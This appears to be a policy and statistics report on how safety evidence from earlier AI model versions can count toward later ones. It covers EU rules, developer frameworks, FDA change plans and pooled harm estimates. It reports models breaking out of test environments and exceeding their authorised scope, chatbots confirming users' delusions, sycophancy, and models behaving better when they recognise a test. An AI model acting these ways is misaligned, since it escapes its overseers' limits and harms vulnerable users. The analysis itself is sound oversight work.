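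The public evidence about Meta's and Google's models comes entirely from one supplier's faulty environment. The evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is not limited to that environment, and a misconfiguration can't explain why Mythos 5 went out of bounds in a test where internet access was deliberate. Training that rewards finishing difficult tasks could produce the same tendency in every developer's models, but the institute's results point to large differences between models. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern", and the later disclosures added less evidence of one than their number suggests.

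The cases also provide little evidence about the products that customers use. Anthropic ran these tests without the filters and monitoring that it uses with its released models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The UK institute also ran its tests with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

The incidents do justify a shared precaution for testing. Anthropic now argues that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in, and this applies to every developer, whatever its models' propensities. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them, according to Semafor. If the break-ins stop as a result, that will show that the precaution works but not whether the models have changed, because they will no longer have the opportunity to break in.

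### Self-harm and delusions linked to chatbots

The other candidate is harm to people who talk to chatbots at length, some of whom have harmed themselves or become caught up in delusions. Regulators have already acted on a whole class of these products. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. It asked what companies had done to evaluate the chatbots' safety, limit harm to children and teenagers, and warn users and parents of the risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the seven companies that received orders included Alphabet, Meta, Snap, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI. They had 45 days to reply. The resolution behind the orders, whose full title appears in PPC Land, covers any company offering "Generative AI Companion Products or Services".

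California went further a month later with SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), which names no company or model. The law defines a companion chatbot as any AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, and some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a general assistant could fall within it even if its developer never marketed it as a companion.

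Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. They must also warn every user that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This warning closely resembles a class-wide drug warning. It applies to every product in the class, and the law has no procedure like the FDA's for exempting products shown to be safer. It also applies to a new version of the model from the first day.

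A legislature can reasonably impose cheap precautions like these on weak evidence, but showing that the models themselves share a dangerous trait takes stronger evidence. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) compared eight models from several developers by running each through the same 16 scripted conversations, each with 12 messages from a simulated user developing a delusion. The replies averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenging the delusion) to 2 (amplifying it). The models suggested help or otherwise intervened in only about a third of the places where that was appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never intervened. All eight confirmed delusions to some degree, but their performance varied widely.

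This is reasonable evidence that the 2025 models shared a weakness, and agreeable replies are a plausible mechanism, since developers commonly train models on users' approval. It doesn't show how often the weakness harms anyone. The users were simulated, and a script can't show whether a real person would have become less deluded after talking to a friend, searching the web or using no chatbot. Records of real users are hard to interpret for a different reason: people who are already unwell or lonely may use companion chatbots more, which would produce a link with self-harm even if the chatbots had no effect. The antidepressant trials avoided this problem by assigning participants at random.

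### How similar developers' models are

If models from different companies tend to fail on the same inputs, a fault found in one is a reason to look for it in the others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions. They counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

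| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed only 6.6 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second, after controlling for accuracy and, on the first, for features such as design and size. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

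Random guessing is a lenient baseline, however. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. If one of three wrong answers attracts 75% of mistakes and the others 12.5% each, two models with nothing else in common will agree on

$$0.75^2 + 2 \times 0.125^2 \approx 59\%$$

of their shared errors, almost exactly the figure for Helm. Much of the agreement could therefore come from the questions. That can't easily explain why more accurate models agree more, unless the questions they still get wrong are the ones with the most tempting wrong answers.

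Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked into this. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time by chance, nearly always because both are right. If they in fact agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.900 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its chosen answer.)

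Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so the difficulty of the questions that capable models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger in models that had been trained to follow instructions, which suggests that developers' later training may be making their models more alike.

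None of this evidence measures harm, and wrong exam answers are a poor proxy for encouraging a delusion or attacking a computer. In Mitra's tests, harmful prompts that worked on one generation of Gemma rarely worked even on another generation, though the search had tuned them to one model, which would make them less likely to work on others.

Many safety tests use one AI model to grade another's replies. Goel and colleagues found that all nine graders they studied gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). If different developers' models share a blind spot, an AI grader from any of those developers may miss the same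 harmful replies in all of them, leading auditors to undercount harms across the whole class.

### Definitions, counts and access

A finding about a whole class of models requires every developer to define an event the same way. Nobody has reclassified the test break-ins by one set of rules, as outside experts did for the antidepressant trials. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs, while the UK institute counted 19 actions in ten runs. Google didn't regard its cases as misalignment and saw no need to publish them, because the model had stopped and, in its view, caused no harm. Counting entries in public databases can also count the same break-ins twice. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in a single entry, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*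 (2026) covers Anthropic's again in a separate one.

Event counts also need a denominator. Six affected runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about one in 12. This difference of about 1,900 times doesn't show that Anthropic's models were safer in its own tests. Only runs in which the connection was actually open can show what a model does with it, and Anthropic's account doesn't include how many of the 141,006 runs met that condition.

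SB 243 will leave a similar gap. From July 2027, each operator must report its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it issued in the previous year, and the law allows nothing else in the report. An operator with 1 million users and one with 50 million could both report 10,000 referrals, although the first would have issued one for every 100 users and the second one for every 5,000. A high count might also mean that the operator is better at recognising people in distress. These reports would be far more useful if they also included the numbers of users and conversations and the model version, which would not identify anyone.

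Someone must then be able to see every developer's data. The FDA could order nine manufacturers to search their trials in the same way, but Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much AI safety testing still takes place inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there are doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Even with good access, an evaluator that sees only one company's records can't detect a pattern across companies. The FTC can compel several companies to answer the same questions. The UK institute can run the same test on several developers' models, but its test had only 122 runs.

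Irregular, which was the source of the problem and did business with all four developers, was the organisation best placed to see the whole pattern in the break-in cases. It told the developers in late July. The public learned of the cases one company at a time over the next seven weeks, and of Google's only after a newspaper reported them.

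## Rules and company practice on reusing safety evidence for a new model

No current rule for AI models specifies how much an earlier version's record should count towards a conclusion about a later one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, because it lets a developer skip some checks on a model that closely resembles one already accepted as safe. American state laws and developers' own policies mostly deal with when a changed model needs a new assessment.

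### Two ways to reuse an assessment under the EU Code

Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign, according to CSET. The Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models and requires developers to assess at least four "systemic" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, such as those to public mental health. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, hosts the full text as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

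A developer must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but it needn't repeat the parts of that model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The developer can reuse parts of the old assessment for an update with new post-training, since EU law counts the update as the same model. If the developer has reason to think that the update materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the update.

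Appendix 2 offers a separate route, which also works between models with different pre-training. It treats each version as a model of its own and lets a developer compare a new one with a "safe reference model". The comparison is made for one systemic risk at a time, so a new version could qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A model can serve as the reference if:

1. it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has passed a full assessment and the EU's AI Office has its Model Report, the document in which a developer explains why the risks are acceptable
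2. the developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new version is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
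3. There are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

The Code requires developers to allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for gaps in what they know about the reference model, but it gives no figure for that margin. In the COVID-19 booster trial, by contrast, anyone could check whether the lower end of the antibody ratio's confidence interval was above 0.67.

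The second condition rules out most successors developers want to release, because a new flagship model is normally more capable than the last. Appendix 2 is better suited to smaller models and to updates that leave capability roughly unchanged.

The clause for older models is lenient. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out, and each could serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. The Code also doesn't state explicitly whether a model that skipped checks as "similarly safe" can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small differences could accumulate, as they did with pacemakers and defibrillators. The safer reading is that every reference released since July 2025 needs a full assessment.

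A safe reference model can lose its status, for example after a serious incident. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete everything it skipped. At the pace of recent Claude Opus releases, three more versions would come out in that time. Another duty limits the resulting risk. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", which the Code defines to include safe reference models, is grounds for updating the Model Report within a reasonable time.

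That definition also covers other companies' models if they appear to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and uses. Evidence of a problem in a similar model can therefore prompt a reassessment without any benchmark comparison, whereas reassuring evidence has to meet the conditions in Appendix 2. Drug regulators can likewise extend a warning to a whole class of drugs on evidence that would not be enough to remove it.

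### What the status exempts a developer from

| Duty | Exemption |
|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation before release | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Updating the Model Report every six months for the developer's most capable models | If the model qualifies on every identified risk |
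| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety framework | If all of the developer's models qualify |

The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how the reference model and the new version each meet their criteria.

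The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) overstates what a developer has to show when it summarises the exemption from external evaluation as applying to a model "already proven comparably safe". Equal benchmark scores are positive evidence about capability, but for propensities the developer only needs to be unaware of any relevant difference.

### A changed propensity with unchanged benchmark scores

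Suppose a developer gives an already assessed base model new post-training that rewards finishing long tasks. On difficult agent tasks, the old version exceeds its authorised scope 1% of the time and the new one 3%, but nobody has measured either rate. Both versions score the same on light tests of general ability and hacking skill.

The change doesn't trigger the condition about new kinds of harm. The developer already has a scenario in which an agent breaks into an outside system, and tripling the rate only makes that scenario more likely. The change doesn't trigger the benchmark condition either, because those benchmarks measure only capabilities.

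The third condition should catch it because it mentions propensities, but the condition depends on known differences or reasonable grounds to suspect them. A developer that never measured out-of-scope actions knows of no difference in them. New post-training could itself be reasonable grounds for suspicion, given that an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Under Appendix 2, however, the developer would make the first judgement about whether such concerns were enough to lose the exemption, and would not need to involve an outside evaluator.

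A test of 100 tasks on each version would be too small to detect the difference reliably. The new version would have about a 22% chance of producing no more out-of-scope actions than the old one, and the difference would reach conventional statistical significance only about 3% of the time. The developer would need roughly 770 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The required safety margin could close this gap if the AI Office interpreted it the way vaccine regulators interpret theirs. The developer would then have to show that the rate had not risen by more than a stated factor. By the formula used earlier for the asthma trials, ruling out a doubling takes about 87 events, or 8,700 runs across the two versions at a rate of 1%. That is feasible for automated tests, since Järviniemi and colleagues collected far more samples for a single paper.

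Frequent testing doesn't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has developers run lighter tests after every phase of post-training. Their purpose is to place the model in a risk tier, and the template bases its tiers on capabilities. The new version in the example would stay in the same tier as the old one. (METR presents the template as an illustration of the rules and doesn't recommend it as sufficient.)

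### Use and criticism of the exemption

There is no well-known case of a developer relying on Appendix 2, and the rules would make one hard to find. Developers send their justification to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a model with this status. CSET criticised this lack of transparency when the Code came out, because it greatly reduces public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. It also makes borrowing evidence across versions harder, since outsiders can't estimate how much versions differ if developers publish nothing about the ones they consider similar.

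Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" in a talk that otherwise praised the Code. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, imagines a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This use of the clause is sensible for risks that depend on capability, because a model that can't help design a weapon is safer in that respect. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a smaller, less capable model can still be more likely to ignore its instructions.

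Before the Code was final, critics argued for a narrower exemption. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) proposed external assessment of every model unless the developer searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to writing and grading one's own exam. The final Code exempts developers after a failed search, as they proposed, but it also exempts similarly safe models. But Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on an earlier draft welcomed the effort to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

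Repeating a months-long biological study on a smaller sibling model would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But Soder and Oueslati's objection is especially strong here, because the developer decides both whether the model is safe and whether anyone else needs to check. A narrower exemption could let developers reuse capability results but still require an outside evaluator to compare the two versions' propensities.

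### What triggers a fresh assessment

Anthropic's policy used to require new evaluations every three months. One round finished three days late, and in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 2 April is organised around Risk Reports, which assess all the company's deployed models together. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company also publishes a system card, which describes a model's tests and results, each time it releases a model. Version 3.3, in force since 26 May 2026, revised the rules for updating an individual model's risk analysis between reports.

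Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Small updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. When OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, it still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

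The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Their published frameworks must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial, so the threshold can differ between companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law after amendments this year.

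| Rule or policy | Main trigger | Does a changed propensity count by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Release, or a material change in capabilities, propensities, tools or use | Yes, if the developer has reason to believe it has changed |
| Anthropic | A system card at each release and a Risk Report every three to six months | Each release is covered anyway |
| OpenAI | A plausible chance of reaching a new capability threshold | Generally not |
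| Google DeepMind | A new model, or a later version with materially greater capability | Not by itself |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified model | Depends on the developer's definition |

OpenAI's and Google's triggers might not require a new assessment of the post-training update in the earlier example, because its capabilities haven't changed. Either company could still test the update, and both routinely do some testing before a release. But the triggers focus on what models can do, and an old assessment can go out of date even when capabilities stay the same.

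### Earlier models in recent assessments

In August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 as a modest improvement on Opus 4. Its policy at the time required a full assessment only for a model "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant at least four times the effective computing power (a measure that includes better algorithms) or six months' worth of further training. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 met neither criterion. It kept the safeguards it had chosen for Opus 4 and voluntarily ran automated tests to check that judgement. This is close to what Appendix 2 allows, because Anthropic relied on the old model's assessment and used lighter tests to check whether capability had changed.

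In February 2026, Anthropic used a predecessor differently, as a marker for when a new model needed more evidence. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5's own record didn't exempt Opus 4.6 from any requirement. Using an old model this way requires much weaker assumptions than treating its good behaviour as evidence about the new one.

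OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how quickly a conclusion about earlier models can stop applying to a new one. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and no earlier OpenAI model had reached it. The comparison with earlier models is fair in that it uses the same scale, but it concerns capability, not propensity.

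OpenAI's May *Frontier Governance Framework* lists insights from other deployed models as a source of evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under that rule, a predecessor's failure to complete an attack in testing is weak evidence that even the predecessor can't complete it.

### The FDA's plans for agreed changes

Makers of AI-enabled medical devices face a similar problem, because they may want to retrain their software several times a year. Congress authorised a solution in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without a new application. The plan has three parts:

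- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The FDA gives the example of software that monitors intensive care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects at least as many real emergencies. If the retrained software turned out to predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer would need a new application before advertising that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

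A change must also keep the device within its intended use, and the manufacturer can't release a version that fails the agreed tests. When a company seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with one that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one modified later under the plan. This prevents drift, which Appendix 2 might allow if a model accepted as "similarly safe" could serve as the baseline for the next.

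Such a plan extends permission to new versions, but each version must pass its own tests. Under the Code, by contrast, a developer can use the old model's assessment to avoid an external evaluation, and the developer decides after training the new model whether the two are similar enough. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would remove much of that discretion. In the post-training example, a plan could permit retraining on the same base model if the rate of out-of-scope actions stayed below a fixed limit over a fixed number of runs.

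This approach would be harder to apply to general-purpose models. An intensive care monitor has one main task and can fail in only a few ways, so its manufacturer can write a test for each. Nobody can do that for a model that millions of people use for different purposes, and a plan would protect only against the harms listed in it.

A developer can also afford to keep retraining until a version passes. If a version exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries 20 such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes. A plan for AI models would therefore need to limit attempts or require fresh test material for each, and the developer would have to report failed versions.

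## Running a pooled safety analysis on a line of AI models

The FDA's change plans fix the tests for an update before the manufacturer makes it. An AI developer could write a similar plan for a pooled safety analysis while the new version is still in training. The steps would be:

1. Define the version and the harm. The plan lists the weights and safeguards that make up the version, and describes the harm precisely enough for two auditors to count the same events.
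2. Test every version on a common set of items with the same graders, and audit a sample of real conversations as well. The common items allow a fair comparison, and the audits guard against models that behave better when they recognise a test.
3. Record what changed since the last version, including the base model, post-training, safeguards, tools and customers.
4. Before release, fix the statistical model and the most evidence that the analysis may borrow.
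5. Audit a minimum number of the new version's own conversations.
6. Check whether the new results conflict with the old record, for example with the gap statistic or a robust mixture.
7. Decide whether to release or keep the version, using a rule that takes into account what each kind of mistake would cost.

The second step has a deadline, because nobody can run new test items on a version after the developer retires it.

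Auditors can sample conversations in different proportions from those in real use. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, separates the mix of cases that an estimate should describe from the mix that testers sample. In the earlier example, 20% of the new version's conversations involved a mental health crisis, and the harm rate was 2% in those conversations and 0.05% in the rest. Auditing 500 conversations of each kind and weighting the results 20 to 80 estimates the overall harm rate as precisely as auditing about 2,000 conversations chosen at random. The auditors must be able to identify the crisis conversations, and they should set the weights from real use before they see the results.

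### A model for versions in order

The basic hierarchical model ignores the order of versions, but neighbouring versions should resemble each other more than distant ones do. A random walk represents this:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \delta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0,\ \sigma^2)$$

θ_t is the log harm rate of version *t*, and δ is the drift, a steady change from each release to the next. The last term is an unpredictable change with standard deviation σ. This σ measures the change between neighbours, whereas τ measures the spread around a common average.

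Suppose auditors know exactly the rate of the version *k* releases back, and also know the drift. Between that version and the current one there have been *k* unpredictable changes, whose variances add up to *k*σ². A record of *E* events has a variance of 1/*E*, so the old version is worth

$$E = \frac{1}{k\sigma^2}$$

events. Dividing by the harm rate converts this into conversations:

| σ | Releases back | Worth in events | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 1,000,000 |
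|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 11 | 11,000 conversations | 11 million |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.2 | 2,200 | 2.2 million |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.4 | 400 | 0.4 million |

If σ is 0.7, a doubling or halving between releases is ordinary, and even unlimited data on the immediate predecessor are worth only about two events. Like the 1/τ² ceiling, these figures are upper limits. An old version's record with *E*₀ events is worth 1/(1/*E*₀ + *k*σ²) events. For a harm that occurs once in a million uses, a predecessor with 10 million checked uses would have about 10 events. At σ = 0.3, those would be worth 5.3 events, or 5.3 million uses of the new version. With only 1 million checked uses, the predecessor's record would be worth about 0.9 events, and the shortage of old data would limit its value far more than σ would.

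The nine pairs of models tested on ODCV-Bench give a rough estimate of σ. After subtracting sampling noise, the mean squared change in the log rate was 0.173, so σ is about 0.42 if each pair counts as one step. A perfectly measured predecessor would then be worth about 6 events, though the 95% range reported earlier for τ implies anywhere from about 3 to 100. A plan could reasonably use a larger σ for a new base model than for a new filter, but nobody has measured how much larger it should be.

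When the old versions show no trend, their order makes little difference. In the running example, a random walk with σ at 0.3 and no drift puts the new version's rate at 0.29%, the same as the hierarchical model with τ at 0.3. Now suppose the three old versions had instead given 10, 20 and 40 harmful replies in 10,000 conversations, doubling each time. The models then predict very different rates for the next version:

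| Model | Predicted rate | 95% range | Worth in events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable, τ = 0.3 | 0.22% | 0.11–0.46% | 7.3 |
| Random walk, σ = 0.3, no drift | 0.35% | 0.18–0.67% | 9.0 |
| Random walk, σ = 0.3, drift estimated | 0.80% | 0.32–2.0% | 4.6 |

The exchangeable model predicts that the next version will be about half as harmful as the last one, only because older versions were less harmful. This is a bad prediction when the lineage is getting worse. Estimating the drift corrects this, but three versions provide so little data about a trend that the predicted range becomes very wide.

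With only a few versions, the analyst should centre the prior for the drift on zero, even if the developer's record is improving and the developer wants to extrapolate the improvement. The analyst should also report the result without any drift. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered a similar extrapolation for self-driving cars, based on the trend in how often human drivers had to take over, and concluded that it isn't suitable for safety claims.

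### How large the minimum sample should be

The minimum sample should be large enough for the conflict check to detect a version that has become much worse. In the running example, the random walk with σ at 0.3 predicts a rate of about 0.25%. Suppose the check flags a version when its observed rate is in the top 5% of what the random walk predicts. Auditors then need roughly 1,100 conversations to have an 80% chance of catching a version with three times the predicted rate. They need about 16,000 to have the same chance of catching a version with twice the predicted rate, because a doubling is not much larger than the changes the random walk already allows for.

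If a harm has a predicted rate of 1 in 1,000,000, detecting a tripling of that rate would take nearly 3 million conversations, even if the old record were equally informative. Few developers could audit that many before release. In such cases, the plan should require staged release, with a fixed number of audited uses at each stage, or rely on tests designed to provoke the harm.

### Testing methods that use earlier results

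Several published methods use past results to make AI testing cheaper or more accurate. They carry over information such as which questions are hard or which graders make mistakes. None of them treats an old version's harm rate as evidence about the new version's rate.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used results from about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions. They treated the older half of the models as history and tested their method on the newer half. From the history, the method learns what each question requires and predicts how likely a new model is to answer it correctly. It then asks more of the questions whose outcome is uncertain. After *n* questions from a set of *N*, the estimated score is

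$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\bar p_t + \frac{z_t - p_t}{N q_t}\right]$$

Here p̄_t is the average prediction over the whole set. For the question asked at step *t*, p_t is the prediction, z_t is the result (1 or 0), and q_t is the probability that the method would choose that question. The second term corrects for wrong predictions, so the estimate is right on average even if the new model is nothing like the old ones.

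Suppose a safety test has 1,000 prompts, and earlier versions suggest a harm rate of 30% on 100 of them and 1% on the others. The best plan uses about a third of its queries on the 100 risky prompts. If the predictions are right, it needs about half as many queries as random sampling. If the new version's rate on the other 900 prompts is really 5%, the estimate still averages the correct 7.5%, but the plan needs almost as many queries as random sampling. Incorrect old evidence therefore wastes queries but doesn't make a dangerous model look safe.

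In experiments with a complete history, Wu and colleagues matched the precision of random samples four to five times as large. Their 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. But these scores describe a fixed set of questions, so the method can't show how often a harm occurs in real use.

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester chose the number of questions in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) presents a version that remains valid even if testers check the results after every question and stop whenever they like. For each possible score, the method places a series of imaginary bets against it, starting with one unit of money. If that score is the true one, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so the method rules out any score for which it does. This would suit audits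 that continue after release. But in simulated tests with 500 questions, results from earlier models helped less when the new model differed from them, and choosing questions at random often worked about as well.

*HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries over information about the graders. It compares their past labels with experts' labels to learn how often each grader misses a real defect or reports one that isn't there, then uses those error rates to correct the grades in a new round that has no expert labels. In a test on a company's 3D models, the experts' labels implied a defect rate of 24%. A majority vote of the graders averaged 11%, while HERO averaged 29% and had a smaller total error. HERO also compares the prompts in the new round with the larger historical set, which reduced random variation by a further 5–10%.

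The method assumes that graders are as reliable on the new version as they were on the old ones. They could be less reliable if the new version's harmful replies are subtler, so experts should recheck at least a sample of grades for each version.

The remaining methods don't use earlier models. HiBayES, which Pilditch describes as a tool for analysing results after testing, uses a hierarchical model to share information between items and tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, which shares information between related subjects, such as coding in Python and in C++. It weights each subject by how often users ask about it, and estimates the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session,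 so it doesn't suit agents that remember earlier work.

HIP-LLM also uses a set of priors and reports the range of results they give. An analysis of successive versions should do the same. In the running example, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the chance that the new version is above the 0.5% limit from about 3% to 18%.

In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt an independent prior and repeatedly run the prompts whose results are most uncertain. On two tests of AI agents, this method needed 43–44% fewer runs to estimate how many prompts a model handles reliably. It saved few runs on a test of harmful requests, because the model responded to nearly all of them the same way.

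| Method | What it borrows | Uses earlier models' results? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Difficulty of each question | Yes |
| Hsu and Shekhar | Difficulty of each question | Yes |
| HERO | Graders' error rates, prompt features | Yes, from earlier rounds |
| HiBayES | Results on other items and tasks | No |
| HIP-LLM | Results on related subjects | No |
| Kher and colleagues | Nothing | No |

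A developer could use the first three in steps two and five of the procedure and still need a random walk or hierarchical model to borrow the harm rate itself.

### When the new version is probably better

Engineers who replace a safety system usually believe that the new one is at least as good, and want to count the old one's record as evidence for it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much the old record can count, given that belief. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a few statements that they can support, rather than specifying a complete prior, which few could defend. The result is the worst case over every prior consistent with those statements.

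Their simplest case assumes that both systems do the same job in the same environment. The assessor knows the old system's failure rate, *p*_A, and has confidence *c* that the new system's rate is no higher. With probability *c*, the new rate is then at most *p*_A. Otherwise it could be as high as 1, so the expected failure rate is at most

$$c\,p_A + (1-c) = 1-(1-p_A)\,c$$

If *p*_A is 1 in 100,000 and *c* is 90%, this limit is about 10%. The excellent old record hardly matters, because the 10% doubt allows for a system that always fails. But such a system couldn't pass even one test. If the new version completes 5,000 independent, representative uses without a failure, the limit falls sharply:

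| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Highest expected rate before testing | After 5,000 clean uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93,000 |

Starting from a flat prior, the expected rate after the same 5,000 uses would be about 1 in 5,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the belief in improvement, which needs to be justified. On ODCV-Bench, misconduct fell in only five of nine model families, which fits the first row better than the last. The table also limits only the expected rate. Even with 90% confidence and 5,000 clean uses, the chance that the new version is worse than the old one could still be 10%, because those uses can't rule out a slightly higher rate.

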